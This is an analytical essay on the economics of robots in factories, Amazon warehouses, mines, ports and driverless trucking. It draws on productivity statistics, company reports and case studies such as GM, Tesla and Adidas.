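Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but save very little. Suppose a worker costs a factory $100 a day. A robot that costs $95 a day displaces that worker as completely as one that costs $30, but it saves $5 instead of $70. A $70 saving lets the factory cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that robots can't do, while a $5 saving benefits almost nobody.

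Taxes can encourage factories to install robots that cost society more than the labour they replace. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. If a worker costs a factory $100, including $20 in tax, a $90 robot that does the same work saves the factory $10, even though the worker's labour costs society only $80.

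In Jones and Tonetti's model, nearly every machine is so-so when it arrives, and the gain comes later. The gain can take a long time to arrive, because at the 3% annual fall in robot prices that Anthropic reports, the price of a $95 robot would take ten years to fall to $70.

The output gains in Spain are also hard to explain if robots save only a few per cent. Some robots also don't displace any workers. *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (Gordon and Ryu, 2026) cites research by Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator showing that firms often buy robots because they can't find workers, and then hire more people.

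On this evidence, the average factory robot has been better than so-so. The next robots could easily bring smaller gains, because manufacturers have already automated most long runs of identical welds and are moving on to work where robots save less.

### Why American productivity stalled while robots spread

American factories had 176 robots per 10,000 workers in 2015 and 307 in 2024, according to Gordon and Ryu. Over the same period, manufacturing output per hour fell by about 3.5%, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics index. It grew by 4.7% a year from 2001 to 2007, but by only 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019.

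Manufacturing productivity has recovered slightly since then, growing by 0.5% a year from late 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.1% a year since 1987, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 0.3%, with a gain in durable goods and a fall in nondurable ones, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The recovery is also patchy across industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) records falls in 14 of 20 manufacturing industries in 2025, although productivity rose by 4.6% in car parts, a large industry with many robots.

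The simplest explanation is that robots were too small a part of manufacturing to make much difference. Gordon and Ryu report that they accounted for 1.1% of manufacturers' spending on equipment in 2021. Economists usually estimate the contribution of a type of equipment by multiplying its share of income by the growth in its quantity. Here is a generous version of that calculation:

1. Triple the 1.1% to include fixtures and engineering, which gives 3.3%.
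2. Assume that equipment earns all the income from capital, and that capital earns half of all income in manufacturing. Robots then earn about 1.7%.
3. Multiply by the growth in robots per worker, about 6% a year from 2015 to 2024. The result is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

Gordon and Ryu put the slowdown at 3.6 points, from growth of 3.3% a year in 1987–2010 to a fall of 0.3% a year in 2010–23. A contribution of 0.1 points from robots would be too small to notice next to that, and it is less than a third of the 0.36 points that Graetz and Michaels found. Either robots bring large benefits that this kind of accounting misses, or the industries that bought robots were also improving in other ways.

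Faulty price statistics are another possible explanation. If this year's machine tool costs the same as last year's but cuts more accurately, factories have produced more value, and the statistics often don't count the improvement. BFI's *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, summarises work by Enghin Atalay and three other economists, who compared the price indices for consumer goods with those for producers' goods. The consumer indices adjust more carefully for quality. The economists estimate that the official figures understate TFP growth by 1.6 percentage points a year for durable goods and 0.5 points for nondurable ones.

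Gordon and Ryu applied similar corrections to output per hour, which raised estimated growth after 2010 from −0.3% to 0.7% a year. The corrections raised estimated growth before 2010 even more, so the slowdown increased from 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Better price data can therefore explain why productivity seemed to fall, but not why its growth slowed.

Some of the slowdown comes from the choice of dates. Manufacturers cut jobs so deeply during the 2008–09 recession that output per hour jumped by 8% in one year, which makes growth before 2010 look better than it was. Moving the dividing line to 2005 reduces the slowdown to 3.5 points, and leaving out the computer industry reduces it to 2.5. BFI attributes nearly all of the decline in TFP growth to computer-related industries, but Gordon and Ryu found that output per hour slowed in all 19 industries they studied.

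Gordon and Ryu blame imports for much of the rest. Foreign competition cut sales and profits, and manufacturers then spent less on new equipment and research. Output from 2000 to 2010 grew more slowly in industries where imports had gained more market share, with a correlation of −0.69. But imports can't be the whole explanation, because productivity slowed more in oil refining, where they had only 5% of the market, than in clothing, where they had 97%.

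They also suggest that a shortage of skilled technicians held back American robot adoption, and contrast the United States with China, where they report 567 robots per 10,000 workers. That comparison is doubtful. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 567 implies about 36 million factory workers, but the country has around 100 million. With 100 million workers, the density is about 200, lower than in the United States.

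The American record is therefore weak evidence against robots, but it does show that they can spread for a decade without a visible effect on productivity in the sector that uses them most.

### Factories that automated too much

In the 1980s General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and machinery, partly to catch up with Japanese carmakers. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots for welding, painting and other work. Journalists described robots that sprayed paint on each other, smashed windscreens and fitted the wrong bumpers. Engineers had automated many steps at once, so a fault at any one could stop the line.

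Meanwhile, GM and Toyota ran a joint plant called NUMMI in Fremont, California, with many of GM's former workers and much less new technology. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with GM's ordinary plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car and had 45 defects per hundred cars, while Framingham needed 31 hours and had 135 defects. Toyota's methods, such as stopping the line to trace the cause of each defect, raised productivity more than GM's robots did.

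Tesla later bought the NUMMI building and tried to automate much of the Model 3's final assembly there. Elon Musk had promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla made only about 2,400 in the entire last quarter of that year. One robot, meant to lay fluffy glass-fibre mats on battery packs, kept failing to grip them. Engineers eventually found that the car didn't need the mats. Tesla removed some robots and a complicated conveyor system, hired more workers, and built another assembly line in a large tent. Musk had already called the excessive automation a mistake and written that "humans are underrated" when Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June 2018.

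Carmakers still use robots mainly to weld and paint car bodies. They leave most of final assembly to people because carpets, wiring and trim bend, and options differ from one car to the next. Some carmakers are now testing humanoid robots on parts of that work.

Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and near Atlanta to make running shoes close to its customers. Each had a target of about 500,000 pairs a year, so together they would have made about 0.25% of the roughly 400 million pairs that Adidas sold annually. The machines suited a narrow range of knitted running shoes, while the company's suppliers in Asia could make almost any shoe and were close to the makers of its materials. Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close both factories and move some of the technology to suppliers in Vietnam and China.

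### What people do in "dark" factories

Chinese companies and newspapers use the term "dark factory" for a plant that can run with the lights off because nobody works on the production floor. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing's Changping district runs around the clock and can make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Machines place components on circuit boards, assemble the phones and test them. People maintain the equipment, and engineers adapt the lines for new models.

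Foxconn's industrial subsidiary reported adding 108 automated machines to an unlit operation in Shenzhen and cutting the workforce there from 318 to 38. Automation removed 96% of the jobs in placing components on circuit boards, 88% in testing and 79% in assembly. Placement is probably easier to automate than assembly because components reach the machines on reels, all facing the same way, while assembly involves more kinds of parts and movements.

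Changying Precision, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, reported a similar change in 2015. It cut the workforce at one plant from 650 to 60 and said the number might eventually fall to 20. The remaining workers monitored the production lines and the computer system that controlled them.

These large labour savings show that machines can do nearly all the routine work in a plant that makes huge numbers of similar products. But a factory with a "dark" line still needs people to bring in materials, replace worn tools, clear jams and prepare the line for the next product.

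Replacing workers with robots also lowers the cost of the final product by a much smaller percentage than it cuts the workforce. Gordon and Ryu cite research that put labour at about 5% of the cost of manufacturing computer hardware. If a computer factory replaced all its workers with machines that cost nothing, its products would become about 5% cheaper. Any larger saving would have to come from the materials, components and equipment the factory buys, including the labour its suppliers use to make them.

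## Robots in warehouses

A warehouse is a structured environment with mapped floors and standard shelves, but the goods on those shelves vary widely. A single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million different products, and new ones arrive constantly, whereas a car factory repeats the same welds all year. In the most automated warehouses, robots now do most of the carrying, but people still pick up most of the items by hand.

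### A paperback's route through the building

At Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, about 3,500 people and a fleet of robots can handle more than a million items a day. Workers unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor by hand, according to Supply Chain Dive, whose reporter toured the site in August 2026. Robots can do this in some places. In February 2026 FedEx announced a pilot of Scoop, a robot that empties trailers of loose parcels.

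Next, someone puts the book on a shelf, which warehouse staff call stowing. Amazon's shelves are fabric towers called pods, divided into compartments about a foot square that hold up to ten items on average. Elastic bands across the front stop items falling out when a robot moves the pod. At Kent, a worker takes the book from a plastic bin, called a tote, and pushes it into a compartment. People do this for Amazon more than 14 billion times a year.

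Amazon introduced its stowing robot, Vulcan, in 2025 as its first robot with a sense of touch. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe how the stowing system works:

1. A person takes items out of totes one at a time, removes anything damaged or unsuitable, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor that feeds three robots.
2. Each robot has a rack with 32 slots, so it can choose among 32 items and doesn't have to deal with whichever comes next.
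3. Cameras photograph the pod. Software estimates how much room each compartment would have if the robot pushed its contents aside, and matches an item to a space.
4. A hook pulls the elastic bands away. The gripper holds the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their inner faces.
5. A thin aluminium plank slides into the compartment and pushes the contents aside, and the belts feed the new item into the gap. Force sensors detect how hard the tool is pressing, so the robot can tell when there is less room than the software predicted.

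The designers left one of the hardest parts of the job, pulling items out of a jumbled tote, to the person in step 1.

The system is meant to stow 80% of items at 300 an hour. If people work at the same speed, one person feeding three robots can get 900 items onto the shelves in an hour, instead of 300 by hand. This cuts labour by two thirds for the items the robots can handle, or by about 53% overall. Stowing 14 billion items a year by hand at 300 an hour would take about 23,000 full-time workers, so the robots would replace about 12,000 of them, less than 1% of Amazon's workforce. The true number is probably somewhat higher because people pause during a shift, although the technicians the robots need would offset some of the difference.

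Amazon has been slow to install Vulcan. As of late 2025, it worked at only a couple of sites and handled only the top and bottom shelves, according to Del Rey (2025) in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*. People have to stretch or stoop to reach those shelves. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon will not expand Vulcan's use until 2027.

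Once the book is in the pod, a wheeled robot called Hercules carries the pod into a fenced storage area. Software called DeepFleet directs the robot traffic, and Amazon says it has cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Workers known as amnesty floor monitors restart stalled robots and clear obstructions from the floor.

When a customer orders the book, a Hercules robot brings the pod to a picking station. A projector lights up the right part of the pod, and a worker takes out the book and drops it in a tote. Vulcan can also pick items, using an arm with a camera and a suction cup (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). Another arm, Sparrow, recognises hundreds of millions of products and tops up partly empty containers with them.

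Amazon tried to combine several of these jobs in a system called Blue Jay, whose arms worked together to pick, stow and consolidate items at one station instead of three. Greenawalt (2025) writes in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* that it could handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. Simulation helped engineers take it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier arms. But by February 2026 Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, though it kept the underlying technology. Engineers can now build complicated robots much faster, but the robots may still not be worth running.

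If the book is the only item in the order, a machine can measure it and wrap it in the right amount of material. People pack orders with several items, using software that suggests a box size and a dispenser that cuts the tape.

Warehouse staff then have to group the parcel with others going the same way. TTownMedia's *Amazon showcases its newest technology at Tracy center* describes this step at a sorting centre in Tracy, California, in 2022. Twenty robot arms called Robin each lifted up to 400 small parcels an hour and set them on wheeled robots, which drove to the chute for each destination. People at 20 other stations placed the larger boxes on the wheeled robots. Newer sites have an arm called Cardinal, which packs parcels tightly into carts, and a robot called Proteus, which takes the carts to the loading dock. Sensors let Proteus move around people without a fence, according to FreightWaves'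 *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

Workers load trailers at the dock. In January 2026 the chief executive of FedEx said that robots for loading and unloading trucks were not ready. FreightWaves' *FedEx moves closer to deploying robots that can load trailers* reports that by July, after several years of tests, the company was expanding its use of a two-armed loading robot at its hub in Hagerstown, Maryland. Amazon has an early concept for delivery stations that would automatically sort and arrange parcels before they go into vans. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Climbs As Amazon Reportedly Plans Automation Initiative* describes a leaked plan for a first pilot in 2028, but Amazon disputes the timetable and the costs.

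Kent's figures suggest that each item takes roughly 72 seconds of labour, if 3,500 people work 40 hours a week and handle a million items a day. Stowing an item at 300 an hour takes 12 of those seconds, and picking one at 400 an hour takes 9. So even a robot that did both perfectly would leave more than two thirds of the work, including packing, loading, moving goods and dealing with exceptions.

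### Why the walking went first

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots come from Kiva Systems, which it bought in 2012 for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). Before the robots, pickers walked the aisles to find each product. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at another Amazon site in Tracy, started as a picker 12 years ago and told Business Insider that he used to walk about ten miles a day.

A robot that replaced Khan in the aisles would have had to find each product, reach past the items around it and grasp it. Kiva's engineers avoided this by having the robot carry the whole shelf, called a pod, to a person at a station, who still grasps the product. The robot touches only the underside of the pod, which is always the same shape, and uses markers on the floor to work out where it is.

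Using robots to move the shelves saved workers a lot of time. According to Carrier Management (2020), the news organisation Reveal found that Amazon expected workers to pick and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones, which cuts the time per item from 36 seconds to as little as 9. If the targets reflect what workers achieved, walking and searching took up about three quarters of a picker's time in traditional warehouses.

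Better robots for carrying pods can add little more to picking speed. When a pod is always waiting at the station, bringing the next one sooner doesn't help workers pick faster. DeepFleet's 10% saving in travel time mostly lets Amazon do the same work with fewer robots. Any further large gain in picking has to come from machines that can grasp items.

In a warehouse with robots, the worker spends nearly the whole shift reaching and grasping. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robotics were associated with a 40% fall in severe injuries but a 77% rise in less severe ones. The study, published in *ILR Review*, uses data on Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. The pattern makes sense if robots take over the most dangerous lifting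 and leave people to repeat a few small movements much faster.

The timing of the injuries supports this. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that minor injuries rose sharply during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The robots are the same in those weeks, but people have to work faster. In online posts the researchers analysed, however, workers at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting".

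Other evidence on severe injuries suggests the opposite. Engadget reports that Reveal found serious injuries to be 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower injury rates than the rest in 2022. Reveal studied the same years as Burtch and colleagues, so newer robots can't explain why their findings differ. They may have defined serious injuries differently, or adjusted in different ways for other differences between the warehouses. The finding that the remaining tasks speed up is more secure, since the picking targets and the seasonal pattern both support it.

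Faster work also makes it harder to estimate how much the robots contribute. If a worker picks four times as many items an hour, part of the gain comes from less walking and part from more effort. Productivity statistics measure labor only in hours, so the whole gain appears as higher productivity.

### Grids and whole cases

Some operators have eliminated aisles. Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026) describes a warehouse in Torrance, California, that the shipping company Maersk runs for the sportswear brand Puma. A metal grid holds up to 175,000 boxes of clothes and shoes in dense stacks. On top of the grid, 170 robots made by AutoStore drive around and lift out the boxes needed for an order, first moving any that are in the way.

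The grid stores far more than shelves do in the same floor space, but people do much the same work as at Amazon. Nearly 100 employees load clothes into the grid and pack the orders by hand.

At full capacity, Torrance would handle about 200,000 items a year per worker, compared with about 104,000 at Kent. The difference is probably due less to the grid than to what each warehouse ships. Torrance sends boxes of merchandise to shops such as Foot Locker, while Kent mostly sends small parcels to people's homes, and these parcels need more picking and packing per item. Walmart's regional distribution centres avoid even more of this handling. The robotics company Symbotic equips them with machines that store whole cases and stack them on pallets for stores, so the machines don't have to pick up individual items.

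### What Amazon expects to save

Amazon had deployed more than a million robots by mid-2025 and employed about 1.58 million people worldwide at the end of that year. The employee count includes office staff, so the ratio of robots to employees is a poor measure of automation in its warehouses. The number of robotic arms matters more for future automation because arms do the grasping, and Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026.

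Amazon says its newest warehouses are about 25% more productive than earlier ones. Yet the Tracy site where Khan works has grown from about 1,000 employees when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). The company attributes the growth mainly to demand. New warehouses usually open well below capacity, so Tracy's growth is poor evidence that robots create jobs. A better test is the number of workers a site needs per order.

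In October 2025 The New York Times published figures of this kind from internal Amazon documents. The article, reproduced by apicciano in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, covers a model warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with about 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees. Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it would have without the robots, and it expected to employ about half as many in 2026. At an older warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, Amazon expected new machinery to process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people than the 4,000 then working there. Items per worker would rise by as much as 57%.

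Amazon's automation team planned to copy the Shreveport design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. It expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by then, saving about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. For 2025–2027, it estimated that the plan would save a total of $12.6 billion and cost under $10 billion. Executives also told the board that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, avoiding more than 600,000 hires.

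Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the views of one team, not its overall hiring strategy. It pointed to the 250,000 people it planned to hire for the coming holiday season, without saying how many of those jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its operations worldwide, said that Amazon had often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in rural delivery depots. Months before the leak, Del Rey had asked Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might eventually need fewer. Brady said it would not, because more orders would bring more exceptions and more machines to maintain.

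The internal figures are at least consistent with one another. The planned savings average $4.2 billion a year. At 30 cents an item, that is 14 billion items, the same number that Amazon's workers stow by hand each year. Estimating the savings from labour costs gives a similar figure. Starting pay at Shreveport is $19.50 an hour, or roughly $58,000 a year including benefits. If the number of avoided hires rises steadily from zero to 160,000 over three years, the savings average about $4.6 billion a year.

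At the pay in Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, 72 seconds of labour costs about 56 cents, so saving 30 cents an item would greatly change a warehouse's economics, even if some of the saving comes from delivery.

These savings are tiny relative to the US economy. With GDP at about $31 trillion, $4.2 billion a year is 0.014% of output, or what the economy adds in two and a half days when it grows by 2% a year. If Amazon avoids all 600,000 hires by 2033, it would save about $35 billion a year before paying for the robots. That is 0.11% of today's GDP, or about three weeks of ordinary growth. These figures leave out the gain if cheaper logistics helps other firms expand. Including that gain roughly tripled the estimates for American railways, but tripling 0.11% would still give only about a third of a percent of GDP.

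### What happened to warehouse productivity

Labor productivity in American warehousing as a whole appears to have fallen from 2019 to 2024, even though companies were installing robots throughout the period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity business cycle trends in selected service-providing industries* (2025) estimates that output per hour in warehousing and storage fell 7.4% a year, the worst result among 31 industries. At that rate, an hour of work would have produced 32% less at the end of the period than at the start.

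In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its warehousing figures using new data, including the 2022 Economic Census. In the revised figures, productivity fell by an average of 4.1% a year from 2019 to 2025, despite a 1.4% rise in 2025. This implies a fall of about 5.2% a year from 2019 to 2024, or 23% in total, compared with 32% before the revision. The bureau still covers the industry, which employed about 1.89 million people in 2025.

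Nearly all of the improvement comes from 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates output by dividing an industry's revenue by an index of its prices, so its published series let readers trace the result year by year. In the table, revenue comes from the bureau's *Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing*, prices from its *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Transportation and Warehousing*, and hours from its *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing*. The other two columns are calculated from those three.

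| Year | Revenue | Prices | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +15.6% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +22.5% | −11.2% |
| 2022 | +12.7% | +14.3% | −1.4% | +10.9% | −11.1% |
| 2023 | +14.3% | +10.0% | +3.9% | −2.9% | +7.0% |
| 2024 | +4.4% | +4.6% | −0.2% | +1.1% | −1.3% |
| 2025 | +5.4% | +3.5% | +1.8% | +0.4% | +1.4% |

Before the revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* showed a 5.4% fall in 2023, where the table now shows a 7% rise. The other years barely changed, but a 12-point swing in one year is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any of these figures.

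The pandemic explains some of the fall in productivity. Companies hired in a rush in 2021 and 2022 to keep up with online orders, and the rebound in 2023, when hours fell and output rose, suggests they had hired too many people. But the fall began long before the pandemic. In the older series, productivity rose every year from 2009 to 2014 and fell every year from 2015 to 2024. In revised data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity in general warehouses, the largest part of the industry, still fell 10% between 2017 and 2019.

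Online shopping can explain a decline that started before the pandemic. Birtwell, an executive at a warehouse software company, points out that picking 25 items for 25 customers takes far more work than picking one case of 25 for a shop. Suppose a worker takes 20 seconds to pick a case of 25 and 10 seconds to pick a single item. If the share of items picked singly rises from 10% to 20%, the average time per item rises from 1.7 to 2.6 seconds, and items per hour fall by 35% although nobody is working more slowly. If robots then cut the time for a single item to 5 seconds, items per hour return to slightly above where they started. A warehouse could therefore double its speed at the fastest-growing part of its work while its total items per hour barely changed.

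However, the bureau measures output by revenue adjusted for price changes, not by the number of items handled. If warehouses charge more for picking single items and the price index treats that as a different service, the extra revenue counts as extra output, and the shift to online orders need not reduce measured productivity. Birtwell's argument works only if the index counts some of the extra service as a price increase. To account for the whole decline since 2019, the index would need to have overstated inflation by about 4.3% a year for six years. That seems high, but an error half that size is easy to believe in an industry whose work was changing so quickly.

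Faster delivery raises the same problem. A warehouse that promises to ship an order the same day needs enough people for the busiest hours, can't hold orders back to combine them, and may have to keep the same product in several cities. Customers value the speed, but measured output rises only if statisticians count next-day delivery as a better service. There is no direct estimate of the effect, but productivity in neighbouring industries fits the pattern. From 2019 to 2025, it fell by 3.6% a year at couriers, which carry individual parcels, and rose by 1.3% a year in long-distance trucking and 2.4% on the main railways, which mostly move goods in bulk.

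It also isn't clear whether the figures include Amazon. Birtwell says that they cover companies whose main business is warehousing and exclude retailers' own warehouses. If so, they omit the industry's largest user of robots, and the decline can't be used to judge Amazon's robots. But the bureau takes most of its data on hours from a survey of individual workplaces, and those hours rose by 22.5% in 2021, during Amazon's hiring spree, which suggests that at least some of Amazon's warehouses are included. In that case, the statistics could include the hours of Amazon's workers without fully counting what they produce, because a retailer doesn't bill itself for storing its own goods.

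## Driverless trucks, automated ports and mines

Outside warehouses, driverless vehicles work best where their owner controls who else can enter. A mining company builds its own roads and can keep other people off them. A port controls its yard but not the ships and trucks that arrive there. No one controls who or what enters a public highway.

### Mines

A haul truck carries rock from a digger to a crusher or a dump, then goes back for more, often around the clock. Komatsu began selling driverless ones in 2008, and Caterpillar followed in 2013. They work roughly like this:

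1. Surveyors keep a digital map of the roads, loading areas and dumps, and update it as the pit changes shape.
2. A central computer sends each truck to a destination and reserves the road ahead of it, so two trucks can't claim the same junction.
3. The truck follows its route by satellite positioning, while radar and laser sensors look for obstacles.
4. The person operating the digger marks a loading spot. The truck reverses into it and leaves when the operator releases it.
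5. Every other vehicle in the area carries a transmitter, so the computer knows where it is and can keep the trucks away.

If the sensors on a driverless mining truck detect something odd, the truck stops and someone drives out to look. The mine loses a few minutes of production. On a highway, a truck that stops in its lane may cause a crash, so its software has to identify the object.

China now has most of these trucks. The data firm GlobalData counted 2,090 in China in July 2025, up from 562 a year earlier, and 1,024 in Australia, up from 927, according to Mining Technology. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420, more than BHP (360) or Rio Tinto (305) had in total. Suppliers report larger numbers for 2026. EACON has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles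 at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Either China's fleet more than doubled in about a year or the suppliers include vehicles that GlobalData leaves out.

Counting trucks also overstates China's capacity, because most of its driverless trucks are much smaller than Komatsu's. Komatsu reached 1,000 driverless trucks in 2026 with one that carries 290 tonnes, and its customers' driverless fleets have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. Mines can also convert their existing trucks to run without drivers. At Roy Hill in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

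Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. The driverless trucks gain those hours, equal to 8% of the year, because they don't stop for meal breaks or shift changes. The extra hours matter because the largest trucks cost several million dollars each, however much they are used.

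More recent claims are similar. Langford, in the mining trade press, puts the productivity gain at 15% to 25% but doesn't explain how it was measured. Huawei, which supplies the network at China's Yimin coal mine, said in 2025 that driverless trucks there did 20% more work than manned ones. Independent comparisons with similar mines that kept their drivers are scarce, so 15% is best read as what a well-run project can achieve. That figure applies only to loading and hauling. If those make up 40% of a mine's costs, the ore becomes 6% cheaper to produce.

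Rio Tinto has also said that its driverless trucks have caused no injuries. The industry's record is good, but there have been accidents. In 2014 a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine turned across the path of a water truck and hit it, slightly injuring the driver. Two driverless trucks collided at the same mine in 2019 after heavy rain. Komatsu now also sells driverless water trucks, which remove one of the last groups of drivers from the haul roads.

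Smaller mines find driverless trucks harder to justify because much of the preparation costs the same for six trucks as for sixty. At a gold mine near Kalgoorlie, EACON fitted six trucks with electronic controls, tested them at another site, and prepared the pit before running them without safety drivers. The trucks started on the day shift only, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026).

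Mines still need people to run the diggers, repair the trucks, clear fallen rock from the roads and supervise the fleet from a control room. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) reports that Australian operators are retraining workers for such jobs.

### Ports

Ports look like the natural next step because standard containers had already replaced most of the irregular objects on the quay. At a highly automated terminal, a crane lifts a container off the ship and puts it on a driverless vehicle, which takes it to the storage yard. There, a crane on rails stacks it and later retrieves it for a truck or train.

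People still operate or supervise the quay cranes, because a ship rolls and shifts during unloading. Others remove the metal locks that hold containers together. When a yard crane lowers a container onto a road truck, an operator in an office often guides the last few inches by camera, because every driver parks slightly differently.

In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. It found that automated ports were "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Freight News reported that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more than automation.

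This result is surprising because automation removes a lot of labour. A conventional gang at one quay crane has eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signalman. Driverless vehicles replace the eight drivers, or 53% of the gang. That is within the estimate of 50–60% less labour per crane in Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*.

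But the forum measured productivity by how much cargo a port handles, not by how much each worker does, so its measure would not show a gain at a terminal that halved its labour and moved the same number of containers. Whether total costs fall depends on the price of the equipment, which is high. Some American operators said that automated cargo equipment takes 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it is due for replacement. One person in the industry thought a terminal needed to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers a year to justify the equipment, and most American ports handle fewer.

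Those views come from *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Two operators, one American and one foreign, told the auditors that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than the conventional kind. Cameras can fail in fog and rain that a person in the cab could see through, and every situation the system can't handle interrupts the work. Safety was a clearer success. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes and none in the months afterward.

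The auditors found too few studies to draw broad conclusions, and the existing studies are often sponsored. In Los Angeles and Long Beach, employer-funded research found that automated terminals processed containers twice as fast. In response, a union-funded study reported that these terminals had grown larger and taken cargo from their neighbours, according to APM Research Lab. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters underestimated some benefits, including quicker truck visits and fewer labour disputes, though labour savings were only slightly better than expected.

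The best evidence that automated equipment can also be fast comes from Chinese terminals. Qingdao's automated terminal reported handling about 60 containers an hour per crane on one ship in 2023, roughly twice the rate common elsewhere. That was a single-ship record, not an average. In the World Bank's 2023 ranking of ports by how long ships spend in them, Yangshan in Shanghai, which has a large automated terminal alongside conventional ones, came first. Salalah in Oman, where people drive the equipment, came second. So automation doesn't have to slow a port down, but a well-run port can do nearly as well without it.

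China also has an advantage in the type of cargo. Some of the largest Asian ports move many containers from one ship to another, which avoids road trucks and their unpredictable parking. Officials in Singapore told the American auditors that this was a key reason for automating there.

Labour contracts also constrain automation in the United States. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment but must hire new workers when they do. A crane that requires new hires can still pay for itself by stacking containers more densely, but the employer gives up much of the labour saving. West Coast employers won the right to automate in 2008. The three American terminals that CBS News describes as fully automated are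 all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

It is hard to say how many jobs the ban protects. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that changes in trade may affect employment more than automation does.

Port operators most often praise the cheapest automation, the cameras and radio tags that identify each truck and container at the gate. Clerks therefore no longer have to walk up to thousands of vehicles a day. Most of the people the auditors interviewed said this kind of technology had improved performance.

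### Trucks on public roads

A driverless truck may only drive on the roads, in the weather and at the hours its developer has approved, which together are called its operational design domain. Aurora, the leading American developer, started in April 2025 with daytime trips between Dallas and Houston. It later added night driving, then a route to El Paso, and then one from Fort Worth to Phoenix. According to Aurora (2026), weather kept its trucks in Texas from driving themselves about 40% of the time in 2025, until new software allowed them to drive in rain, fog and strong wind.

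City streets are harder for driverless trucks than highways, so many companies planned around transfer hubs. A local driver brings the trailer from the warehouse to a yard beside the highway, a driverless truck hauls it to another yard, and a second local driver takes it to the customer. The driverless truck therefore avoids school crossings and cramped loading bays. Aurora is now preparing routes that run directly to customers' premises, which would avoid the two handovers.

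Some developers began on emptier roads. Kodiak supplies trucks that haul sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas, much of it over private dirt roads. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions expects to have 100 of the trucks by summer 2027. Kodiak plans to open a driverless route for IKEA between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*.

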